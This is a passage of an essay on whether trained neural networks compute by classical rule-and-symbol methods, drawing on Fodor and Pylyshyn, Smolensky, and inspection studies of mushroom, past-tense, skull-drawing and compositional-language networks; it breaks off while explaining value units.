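# Testing by inspection whether trained neural networks solve problems in non-classical ways

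## Symbolic models, neural networks and the claimed difference between them

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. A training procedure shows the network examples and adjusts the connection strengths until its answers are right. Nobody programs the steps, and the people who ran the procedure may not know how the finished network gets from question to answer. In an older approach, which long dominated psychology and artificial intelligence, people wrote the steps by hand. Its models store statements as structured strings of symbols and apply rules that turn some strings into others. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call such models classical, or symbolic.

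In the 1980s several researchers began to present neural networks as a rival to classical models. They claimed that a trained network solves problems in a different way, without applying rules to symbols at all, and doesn't just have different parts. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can try to check this claim by reading every weight and recording the activity of every unit while the network works. What to look for depends on what "applying rules to symbols" means, which needs careful definition.

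### What makes a model classical

Modus ponens is the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A classical machine that performs it might keep a list of expressions in memory and follow a single rule: whenever the list contains both X and an expression of the form "if X then Y", add Y. Given "if it is raining then the pitch is wet" and "it is raining", the machine adds "the pitch is wet".

X and Y are variables that can stand for any expression of the right form. X could be "it is raining" or "the valve is shut and either the pump or the gauge has failed". The machine needs no information about rain or pumps. It compares the words between "if" and "then" with the other expressions on its list, and when it finds a match, it copies the words after "then". If the list contains "if it is raining then the pitch is wet" and "the pitch is wet", the machine adds nothing, because the second expression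 matches the words after "then" and not the words before it. Nothing about rain follows from these two expressions, since a sprinkler could have made the pitch wet.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view of the mind against the new neural networks. They set two conditions that define a classical model. First, it has both simple and complex representations. The complex ones contain simpler ones as parts, and their meaning depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. For example, "If P then Q" literally contains "P". Second, the model's processes must operate on representations by virtue of their structure. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into "P" works however long the parts are, so it turns "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into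 "(A or B or C)".

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this literally. The parts of a symbolic expression must correspond to physical parts or properties of the machine, and those physical counterparts must cause what the machine does next. A system that contains symbolic expressions but runs without regard to their structure fails the second condition. Anyone inspecting a network must therefore show that the rest of the network uses the state from which one could work out that P is the antecedent, as well as that such a state exists.

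A machine can also be classical without storing its rules as text in memory or working one step at a time. If its wiring carries out modus ponens on any expression of the right form, it is classical even if "if X then Y" appears nowhere inside it. So the absence of written rules in a network, and the fact that everything in it happens in parallel, don't show whether it is classical.

### How a feedforward network computes

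The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* divides a network's units into input units, which receive the problem, output units, which give the answer, and hidden units in between. In a feedforward network, activity runs only from input to output. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and passes the sum through an activation function, which typically maps it into a fixed range.

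A small example has two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and three units that compute: two hidden units and one output unit. Its job is to report whether exactly one of the two statements is true. All three units use the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns large negative sums into values near 0 and large positive sums into values near 1. Here are weights that work, chosen by hand:

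- *h*₁ = σ(10*p* + 10*q* − 5)
- *h*₂ = σ(10*p* + 10*q* − 15)
- output = σ(10*h*₁ − 10*h*₂ − 5)

The constants −5 and −15 are biases, fixed amounts that each unit adds to its sum. Suppose the first statement is true and the second false. The hidden units receive sums of 5 and −5, and their activations are 0.993 and 0.007. The output unit then receives 9.93 − 0.07 − 5, or about 4.87, which the logistic function turns into 0.992. The other cases go the same way:

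| *p*, *q* | Hidden vector (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0.007, 0.000) | 0.007 |
| 1, 0 | (0.993, 0.007) | 0.992 |
| 0, 1 | (0.993, 0.007) | 0.992 |
| 1, 1 | (1.000, 0.993) | 0.007 |

The middle column gives the hidden vector for each input, which lists the activation values of the hidden units. These values show how the network computes its output. The first hidden unit turns on when at least one statement is true, the second turns on only when both are true, and the output unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off. A single unit of this type connected directly to *p* and *q* could not compute the same output.

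Real networks get their weights from training. In the most common procedure, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. The procedure presents an example, compares the output with the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. If the small network above gave 0.6 when both statements were true, where the correct output is 0, the procedure would lower the weights from the hidden units that were active, then adjust those units' incoming weights according to how much each unit contributed to the error.

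The training data fix what the inputs and outputs stand for, but nothing fixes what a hidden unit stands for, and its role is often less clear than in a hand-made network. NETtalk, a well-known network of the 1980s, converted written English into codes for speech sounds. According to the Encyclopedia, analysis of its hidden units showed that training had produced two characteristic patterns of activity, each spread across all the hidden units, rather than one unit for vowels and another for consonants.

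### The claim that networks compute differently in kind

Connectionists use neural networks to explain the mind. One of their best-known early examples is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. The classical account of the past tense is a rule (add "-ed") and a list of exceptions, but the network used one set of weights for both. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs outside its training set. During training it also produced errors such as "broked", much as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that it did badly on some new regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks match patterns and cannot master general rules.

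In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the computer scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) tried to define the supposed difference in kind precisely. He noted that a symbol in a classical model both refers to something, such as rain, and is the thing that rules operate on. In a network, these roles are separate. What a classical model would treat as one symbol corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units. The activity of a single unit is a subsymbol, and subsymbols take part only in arithmetic. In the past-tense network, for example, the word "go" is a large pattern over units for very fine features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". An operation that is one step in a classical program, such as fetching an item from memory, may result from many small numerical changes in a network.

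Smolensky's central hypothesis is that equations at the level of units and weights describe the system completely and precisely, whereas a description at the level of concepts and rules is incomplete, informal or only approximately right. He limited this claim to what he called intuitive processing, which covers perception, fluent speech and the practised judgment of experts. He expected the conceptual description to fit quite closely when someone consciously follows a rule. He compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian mechanics, since Newtonian mechanics approximates what quantum mechanics describes accurately.

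The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, thought that this put too much weight on exactness. He suggested that perhaps no level can be described completely and precisely, since neural tissue may fit any formal model only roughly. The useful generalizations may be the approximate ones at higher levels, as the gas laws often are, even though the motion of molecules underlies them. The objection seems good, and it matters for inspection because, if every symbolic description of a network is a little inaccurate, some inaccuracy alone cannot show that the network is non-classical.

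### Systematicity and the dilemma for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn made another criticism, based on which mental abilities occur together. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate it with a pair of sentences. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This property is called systematicity, and the argument is that a theory of the mind should explain it.

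A classical model does so with almost no extra machinery. It represents the first sentence as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), a relation with three slots and a name in each. A system that can build this has the relation and the names, so it can also build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*). To infer "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from the first sentence, the system replaces the name in the first slot with a variable, and the same operation works for any name.

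The basic design of a network does not guarantee this. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Given "C and D", the tape machine writes C with no change to its construction, while the network needs two more nodes and another connection. The network's labels are there for the human reader, and it would run exactly as before if someone swapped them all around, so the label "A and B" does not show that the node has A as a part.

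In their view, spreading a concept over many units doesn't give a network's representations classical structure. The concept *cup* may correspond to a set of units for features such as having a handle, but "has a handle" is not a part of *cup* in the way that the word "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". If that is correct, showing that a network's representations are distributed, as NETtalk's were, does little to settle whether they have classical structure.

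A connectionist might represent "John loves Mary" by switching on three units: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. Representing "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then switch on the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would distinguish these sentences, but the number of units needed would approach the number of sentences in the language. The remaining option is to give the features themselves parts in a definite arrangement, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said brings back classical structure.

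This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. A network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, while a network with them is only the hardware on which a classical system runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted the second option as possible. They granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but denied that this would make connectionism a theory of thinking. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they held that the internal states of a network that merely implements a symbol system would be irrelevant to psychology.

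Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed an explanation but rejected the dilemma. He proposed tensor product representations, which combine a vector for each element with a vector for its position, as a way for networks to have something like constituents without becoming classical machines. The argument from systematicity also has a weakness, which Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge. One can write a classical system that allows only Ann in the first slot of *I*. It would be more complicated than the ordinary version, and nobody would have a reason to write it, but it would be classical and unsystematic. Classical models are therefore systematic only by default, and the argument depends on which kind of theory can explain systematicity with fewer ad hoc assumptions.

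The argument shows that a network's design doesn't guarantee structured representations, but it leaves open whether a particular network has them after training, which is the main question when inspecting one. Researchers also still dispute how systematically trained networks behave.

### The function, the algorithm and the hardware

Some of this dispute is easier to follow with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: the function a system computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs; its algorithm, meaning the representations it uses and the steps it takes; and its physical realization, meaning the parts that carry out those steps.

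*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) describes an unusual algorithm for adding two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts 1 from the second and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. It computes the same function as the column method taught in school, but the steps are different. Adding a million to a million takes a million rounds with the first algorithm and seven columns with the second. Either algorithm could run on a silicon chip, or on a neural network whose weights make its units behave like the switches in a computer.

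The dispute over networks is about their algorithm, which lies between the function they compute and the way they are realized. If a network and a rule-based program both accept the valid arguments in a test and reject the rest, they compute the same function on those arguments, but their algorithms may differ. The network's weighted connections are part of its realization and don't settle the question either, since both sides in 1988 agreed that such connections can carry out classical computation, within the limits of a finite memory.

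Chater and Oaksford also used their slow method of adding to argue that facts about hardware can rule out algorithms. Neurons are slow, and estimates at the time allowed about a hundred steps in sequence for any mental act that takes less than a second. Most people can add a million and a million in that time, so the brain cannot be counting up one by one. On this ground, they accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's verdict that networks are implementations but denied that this made networks irrelevant to psychology.

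There is another reason to specify whether a claim about symbols concerns a network's function or its mechanism. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a symbolic system can correctly describe the function while the underlying mechanism only approximates that system. Current networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems, so it would be odd if their behaviour did not look symbolic.

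### Three positions, and what each predicts

In a 1988 reply to his critics, Smolensky set out a spectrum of views on how a network relates to a symbolic model of the same task, including implementationalism, eliminativism and limitivism. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, still use these names in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Each of the three views implies something about what a careful inspector would find in, say, a network that had learned modus ponens, though none is a procedure for reading weights.

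Implementationalism is the view that a network can match a symbol system only by implementing one. For Smolensky, a network implements a symbolic program only if its states, described at the higher level, change exactly as the program specifies. An inspector should then find a state that stands for P, and recognizably the same state inside the network's representation of "if P then Q". The inspector should also find one mechanism that delivers the consequent, whatever the consequent is about. Defenders of the view can always say that the symbols are somewhere in the network. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) criticizes people for invoking implementation to defend against the challenge from networks without deriving any prediction from it. An inspector can test the view only if someone says beforehand which states are meant to be the symbols.

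Eliminativism holds that theories of cognition can do without symbols, because networks succeed without them. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word for a more radical doctrine, that psychology can do without mental representations of any kind, which connectionists did not hold. In the strict version of eliminativism about symbols, no description of the network at any level resembles the symbolic program, except by coincidence. According to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), Pinker and Prince defined an eliminative network in much the same way, as one with no principled mapping onto symbols. If eliminativism is right about the modus ponens network, the inspector should find units or patterns that respond to combinations of input properties and give the right verdicts, without anything in the network standing for the antecedent as such. This is hard to establish,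 because a failure to find symbols may only mean that the inspector looked for the wrong ones.

Limitivism, Smolensky's own view, is that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly realizing them. If so, an inspector should find states that correspond to P and to its position, and a symbolic description should predict most of what the network does. That description should also get some behavior wrong in ways that can be explained by the network's numerical values. Limitivism is hard to tell apart from implementationalism in practice, since even an ordinary computer makes occasional physical errors and nobody calls it approximately symbolic. It would help to know whether the deviations are just noise or contribute to the network's performance, a question McCoy and colleagues leave for future work.

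Researchers use a few basic tools to inspect trained networks. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as which statement is the antecedent, from the network's hidden vectors. Ablation means removing or silencing part of a network to see what changes. Older papers call it lesioning, and Smolensky recommended it for NETtalk in 1988. In an intervention, the researcher changes a hidden vector in a chosen way and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, McCoy and colleagues edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

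A successful probe shows that information about the antecedent is present in the hidden vector, which is relevant to the first condition in Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. Their second condition is about causes, and a probe can't test it because it doesn't change how the network runs. To find out whether the structure affects what the network does, a researcher has to alter it.

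## Why success on a task does not reveal the method

Test results alone don't show whether a task needs rules or whether a network has learned them, although wrong answers rule out more possible methods than right ones do. People on both sides of this dispute have still often argued from test results, because testing a network takes far less work than inspecting how it works inside. Some take right answers to mean that the task doesn't need rules, while others take them to mean that the network has learned the rules. When a network gives wrong answers, critics conclude that it has no rules.

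### Many algorithms for one function

The philosopher István Berkeley uses multiplication as an example in *Connectionism Reconsidered*. Most people learn at school to work out 37 × 26 by multiplying 37 by 6 and by 20 and adding the results (222 + 740 = 962). Another method, multiplication à la russe, needs only halving, doubling and adding. A person using it writes the two numbers side by side, then repeatedly halves the left one, dropping any remainder, and doubles the right one, until the left one reaches 1. The answer is the sum of the right-hand numbers that stand next to an odd number.

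| Left | Right | Add the right-hand number? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 26 | yes |
| 18 | 52 | no |
| 9 | 104 | yes |
| 4 | 208 | no |
| 2 | 416 | no |
| 1 | 832 | yes |

The sum 26 + 104 + 832 is also 962. The method works because 37 = 1 + 4 + 32, and the odd numbers on the left mark these three powers of 2. According to Berkeley, pocket calculators multiply this way because the method is easier to build into digital circuits. He adds that the user has no easy way to tell which method the calculator uses.

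A test checks only which output a machine gives for each input. Both methods give the same output for every pair of positive whole numbers, so no number of multiplication problems can show which one a machine uses. The same holds for any other function, since there is always more than one way to compute it. Correct answers therefore don't identify the algorithm, even if the test covers every possible question. Real tests cover only some of the questions, so they don't even establish which function the machine computes.

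A machine can always solve a task with a finite number of inputs by using a list. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which could be "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A machine can handle all four by storing each as an unbroken whole, with no separate part for Ann. Its behavior looks perfectly systematic, and a list is probably the most efficient design for such a small language.

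In 1984 Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Berkeley adds that strongly equivalent systems should share behaviours that nobody designed into them, such as mistakes. Someone who believes that 7 × 6 is 44 will get 964 for 37 × 26 by the school method. A machine that multiplies by halving and doubling never uses 7 × 6, so it can't make that mistake. If researchers record errors and timing as well as right answers, they can sometimes tell which of two algorithms a system uses, provided someone has thought of both.

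Berkeley also suggests that the problem may be less serious in practice, because some tasks may have few workable algorithms, or only one. His group trained a network to judge logical arguments and found close analogues of the textbook rules in it, and he wonders whether those rules are the only way to do the task. He treats this as an empirical question, which seems right, but answering it would require training several networks on the same task and inspecting each one.

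### Whether an unread network explains anything

Psychologists who train networks have a further reason to care about the algorithm, because they usually want to explain how people do something. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey concluded that networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of such theories, though they may help people develop theories. According to Dawson and Medler's *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (1996), he concluded this because researchers rarely understand how their networks work inside.

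Green makes a similar complaint in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, using an invented historian who wants to understand revolutions. The historian trains a network to predict results such as a revolution or a failed uprising from descriptions of the economy, public morale and popular political ideas. Between the inputs and outputs are 72 units, which he calls a distributed representation of the political situation. The network performs very well, but he has learned very little about revolutions, and nobody would conclude from its design that revolutions have 72 components. In a symbolic model of grammar, by contrast, each rule has a specific function. Deleting the rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases makes the model produce ungrammatical phrases of a predictable kind, whereas a large network would probably perform just as well without unit 123.

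Mark Seidenberg replied to this kind of criticism in 1993, in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*. He distinguished two uses of networks. Psychologists can build a network to simulate a theory they already have, using it as a kind of statistical tool for analysing complex data. They can also treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many areas, and derive theories from them that explain behaviour as well as describe it. Dawson and Medler quote him as writing that networks obscure existing concepts.

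The reply works for principles that hold whichever algorithm a particular network learns. Such principles may be all a psychologist needs to explain why people learn common words before rare ones. But the reply doesn't help settle whether a network solves its task without rules, because the same principles of learning could produce a network that uses rules or one that doesn't. On that question, McCloskey's objection stands until someone inspects the network to see how it works.

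### The mushroom networks

Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta tried to answer the objection by doing that. Dawson and Medler used a standard set of 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species, each listing 21 features such as odour, gill size and stalk colour. In the set, 4,208 mushrooms are edible and 3,916 are poisonous or not safe to recommend. A procedure with five questions can separate the two groups. For instance, a foul smell marks a mushroom as poisonous, and a smell of almond or anise marks it as edible. An odourless mushroom can pass the first four questions and still fail the last because it has bruises.

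The network had four hidden units and one output unit. All five were value units, which have a bell-shaped activation function and respond most strongly to a narrow range of total input. After 108 passes through the data, the network classified every mushroom correctly. The researchers then recorded each hidden unit's activation for each mushroom. The values fell into separate bands, and the researchers worked out what the mushrooms in each band had in common.

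One of the four units responded to foul odour. A second responded to a combination of gill, stalk, veil and ring features that only inedible mushrooms had. A third responded to groups of related mushrooms, some edible and some poisonous, and the fourth responded strongly to a particular class of edible mushrooms. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 activated none of the four units, and the network classified them as edible by default. The other 144 strongly activated the third unit, as some poisonous mushrooms did. The network distinguished these edible mushrooms from the poisonous ones by combining the signals of the third and fourth units, in three combinations that each covered 48 mushrooms.

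So the network treats a mushroom as edible unless something counts against it. It also checks everything at once, whereas the procedure goes through its questions one at a time. The two agree on all 8,124 mushrooms, but they could differ on a new one, because the network would classify as edible any mushroom whose description left all four units inactive, however strange it was. This reading also answers the question that Green thought couldn't be answered for networks. The odour unit is there because the network couldn't detect foul smells without it.

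In 2000 the Alberta group reported three further studies on the same mushrooms. They first used ordinary machine-learning techniques to make a decision tree, a branching series of questions about features that ends in a verdict of edible or poisonous. They then tried to build this tree into a network with a method called extra output learning, which trains the network to produce further answers based on the tree as well as the verdict. All the outputs depend on the same hidden units, so an error in any of them changes the weights into those units. Training therefore favours hidden units that make the same distinctions as the tree. When the researchers examined the trained network, they found a perfect mapping between its internal structure and the tree.

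Finally, they trained a second network on the same problem without the extra outputs. Its reading showed a different algorithm.

The pair shows that trained networks can give the same answer in every case by different methods. The multiplication example shows this only for methods that people designed. The pair also tests the method of reading networks. The group knew which tree they had tried to put into one network, and they found it there but not in the other. If they had found it in both, the method might find trees everywhere, or the problem might lead every network to the same tree. For mushrooms, at least, Berkeley's hope that a task might have only one workable algorithm is wrong.

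The comparison is imperfect because the two networks match only on the output they share. The network with extra outputs had to compute more than the verdict, and it could not have given the extra answers without representing the tree's distinctions internally. This makes the mapping less surprising.

More importantly, a different algorithm may still be a classical one. Dawson and Medler themselves use the word "rules" for how their earlier network handles the last 144 mushrooms, and a programmer could easily write those rules down. The decision tree is classical only in a weak sense. It tests a fixed list of features, with no variables and no complex expressions built from simpler ones, so it uses little of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The mushroom networks show that verdicts don't reveal the algorithm that produced them, but they don't show a network doing without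 rules in a task where rules over structured symbols would have been the obvious method.

### What the past-tense network was given

The past tense of English verbs looked like such a task. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded from the success of their 1986 network that one can explain how children learn the past tense without treating a rule as anything more than a description of the language. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* still cites this work for the view that networks may force cognitive scientists to give up symbols altogether.

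The network's success was not enough to support that conclusion. No one had written "add -ed" into the network, but people had made many other decisions about what went into it, which Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever examined in 1988.

The regular past-tense ending depends on the last sound of the verb. "Walk" ends in a voiceless sound, made without vibrating the vocal cords, and takes a *t* sound. "Jog" ends in a voiced one and takes a *d* sound, while "want" takes an extra syllable. A learner starting with only a stream of sound would have to discover that the end of the word matters, and which properties of the last sound are relevant. The network didn't have to discover either, because each of its input units stood for a phonetic feature of one sound together with features of its neighbours. The edge of the word counted as a neighbour, so some units were already specific to the end of the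 word. Lachter and Bever called such built-in assumptions TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes".

The coding mattered even more because the part of the network that learned had no hidden units. Hidden units can recode the input into new features, as they did in the hand-made example with two statements. Without them, training could only adjust the weights on the features that Rumelhart and McClelland had provided. The coding already included a linguist's analysis of English sounds, so the network's success can't show that such an analysis is unnecessary.

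The network's childlike errors, such as "broked", are similarly weak evidence. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on a small set that included many irregular verbs, and later on a much larger set of mostly regular ones. Pinker and Prince objected that this change in the training set caused the errors. Children probably don't hear such a sudden increase in regular verbs. Success on the task was therefore poor evidence of whether the network contained a rule for "-ed".

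### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the picture, so one can see the network's complete behaviour at a glance, and there are no untested pixels where the two networks might differ. One can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture of its response at every position.

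One skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program made a new generation by varying the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units and connections. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues made the other skull by giving the evolved network's layout new random weights and training it to match the Picbreeder skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing errors by many small changes to the weights.

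The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists in later ones, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. A single unit with a bell-shaped activation function can create this symmetry, because it gives the same value for *x* and −*x*, where *x* is the distance to the right of the centre line. Later units that receive this value instead of *x* produce the same output on both sides. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden units form a patchwork through 12 layers, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

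Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and observed the effect on the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth and changing another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight smeared the picture and broke its symmetry. They call the trained network's organization fractured, because it computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another.

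*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this hypothesis in terms of two kinds of equivalence, pointing out that two representations can match on every output anyone observes and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them. The skulls illustrate this, since the pictures match until someone changes a weight.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is tidy in combinations of units rather than in single ones. They used a statistical method that finds the main directions in which the activations vary, and they also changed many weights together in random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network and meaningful changes in the evolved one. These results make hidden tidiness less likely but don't rule it out, because there are many other ways to combine units. People also picked the evolved skull out from a vast number of shapeless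 blobs, so it is weak evidence of how often tidy networks arise.

The architecture doesn't explain the difference either, because the two skull networks have the same layout and differ only in their weights. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, sensibly argues that identifying the brain's algorithms requires evidence about its architecture, meaning the organized components on which the algorithms run, but such evidence would not distinguish these two networks.

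Neither network manipulates expressions with parts, so the skulls don't directly compare a classical solution with a non-classical one. They do offer a similar comparison, because only the evolved network has something like a general rule that whatever goes on the left also goes on the right. Nobody could tell from the picture that the trained network lacks such a rule.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in the same way. Their first example is GPT-3, a model from 2020. When asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it gave the correct total of 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it uses different algorithms in different contexts. But the skulls show the risk of inferring algorithms from outputs. GPT-3 might have used a single algorithm for addition, which received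 slightly wrong numbers when the question was about animals.

They also accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but say the disorder may still be there. This is possible, since the network trained to draw the skull produces a perfect image despite its internal disorder. But then errors count in favour of their hypothesis and correct answers don't count against it, so only inspecting a network's internals could refute it.

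### What follows when a network fails

The most detailed recent argument from failure concerns a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained the network, a transformer of the type behind current language models, on a long series of small invented languages. In each language, some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network receives some worked examples and must then produce the right row of discs for a new phrase, without any change to its weights. One colour word appears in the examples only on its own, so the network must combine it with the instructions for the first time.

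Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They gave it 100 random phrases in the language of the original test and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 phrases, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the other 24. It could handle a phrase of the form "X surround Y after Z thrice" when X, Y and Z were all the new colour word. When X was a familiar colour word and the other two were the new one, it gave the intended answer only 46 percent of the time, or 70 percent if another reading of the phrase also counts as correct.

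Accuracy also depended on the colour. On the same phrase, the network was right 62 percent of the time when green was the new colour and 16 percent when it was yellow. Shuffling the worked examples raised accuracy for yellow to 41 percent.

In training, the instructions had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably toward the upper end. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any instructions that produced four discs, it was unreliable at four, although it had seen three and five.

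*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* also questions the successes of Lake and Baroni's training method. If one ignores which words stand for which instructions and colours, 179 of the 200 validation problems used a combination of instructions that had already occurred among the 100,000 training problems. So the network might have memorized the combinations and only worked out what each word meant. On the worst problem, it was right 41 percent of the time and kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice".

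These failures show that the network can't be running the intended program cleanly. A program that follows the rule "X thrice gives XXX" copies whatever X stands for, so it would do equally well with green and yellow. Right answers could never have ruled that program out, so in this sense an inspector learns more from failure than from success.

The failures don't support the further claim that the network has no structured representations. The person who believes that 7 × 6 is 44 gets sums wrong while following a rule-based method, and the mistake is a clue to that method. A classical program could also have separate instructions for repeating something twice, three times and so on up to eight, but none for nine. It would be just as classical as the program that Goodale and Mascarenhas themselves describe, which allows only Ann in the first slot of a sentence. A network might also represent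 the structure correctly but make mistakes when it writes out the answer. Researchers have found compositional vectors inside networks that generalize poorly.

People make mistakes too, but defenders of the classical view don't conclude that human thought lacks structure. They distinguish competence, which is what a system can do in principle, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and circumstances. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept the distinction and note that someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name. But they argue that a limited memory can't explain the failures on length, since repeating a disc once should be easier than repeating it twice. Their argument seems sound for memory, but it leaves open other explanations, such as a learned bias toward outputs of a familiar length. Nobody has yet tested people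 on the new phrases, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

The paper's main argument doesn't depend on the failures. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, and even a perfect score wouldn't explain why. Lake and Baroni would still have to show why their training guarantees systematic behaviour, or explain that behaviour where it occurs. This argument seems right. The paper ends with a broader claim, that current networks of generic design neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Detailed tests of one small network are limited evidence for so broad a claim. For large language models, the paper cites the 58 percent that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored on Lake and Baroni's task.

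*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which Lake later wrote with Thomas Griffiths and three other researchers, makes a different argument. For decades, people inferred symbols in the mind from certain abilities: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing an unlimited range of new sentences, and learning from a few examples. They assumed that only a symbolic system could have these abilities. Networks now show them too, to a degree that the paper considers comparable with people. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. People also fall short of the symbolic ideal. They judge an argument's logic partly by whether they find its conclusion believable, and language models judge it partly by how likely their training data make the conclusion. The paper concludes that these abilities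 are no longer evidence that the mind uses symbolic algorithms, and that anyone who thinks it does needs new kinds of evidence.

Some of the support for this has weakened. The paper cites Lake and Baroni's network as one of those able to combine familiar parts, but Goodale and Mascarenhas later found many failures in it. The argument doesn't depend on that network, however, because it also rests on the abilities of large language models.

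The weak point is the assumption that these networks are not themselves symbolic systems. If a language model combines ideas by running something like a symbolic program on its hidden vectors, then it is another symbolic system with the ability, and the old inference still holds. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* leaves open whether networks implement symbolic systems, do without them or fall somewhere in between, and it calls for researchers to find out by changing the networks' internal representations. It also asks for a clearer account of when one system counts as implementing another. Without that account, two people could agree on every detail of how a network works and still disagree about whether it uses symbols.

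## Reading hidden units in a network that judges logical arguments

Logical arguments are a harder test than mushrooms for the view that networks work without rules, because the textbook way to tell whether an argument is valid is to apply rules to structured symbols. A network that does the task in some other way should look different inside. In their 1991 book *Connectionism and the Mind*, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a suitable task, in which a network must identify the type of each of 576 short arguments and judge whether it is valid. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained their own network on these arguments. *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, their paper, also introduced the method of reading hidden units that the Alberta group used on its mushroom network.

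### Value units

Berkeley and colleagues designed the method for value units, the bell-shaped kind that the mushroom network also used. The activity of a value unit depends on how far its total input is from one particular value, μ:

activity = exp(−π(*net* − μ)²)

Here *net* is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The activity is 1 when *net* equals μ, 0.46 when *net* differs from μ by 0.5, and 0.04 when they differ by 1.

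The formula reproduces the figures that Dawson (2013), in *Mind, Body, World*, gives for a network that identifies four types of musical chord. The network has one input for each of the 12 notes in an octave. One of its hidden units has a weight of 0.75 from six of the notes and −0.77 from the other six, with the two groups alternating up the keyboard, and its μ is −0.03. A sixth chord, such as C, E, G and A, has two notes from each group, so its weights add up to −0.04. This is almost exactly μ, so the activity is 1.00. Major sevenths also have two notes from each group and produce the same activity. For the major triad C, E and G, the weights add up to −0.79 and the activity is 0.16. A dominant seventh has three notes from one group and one from the other, and the activity is 0.00. The 48 chords therefore produce only three levels of activity in this unit, and a plot of them would show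 three bands.

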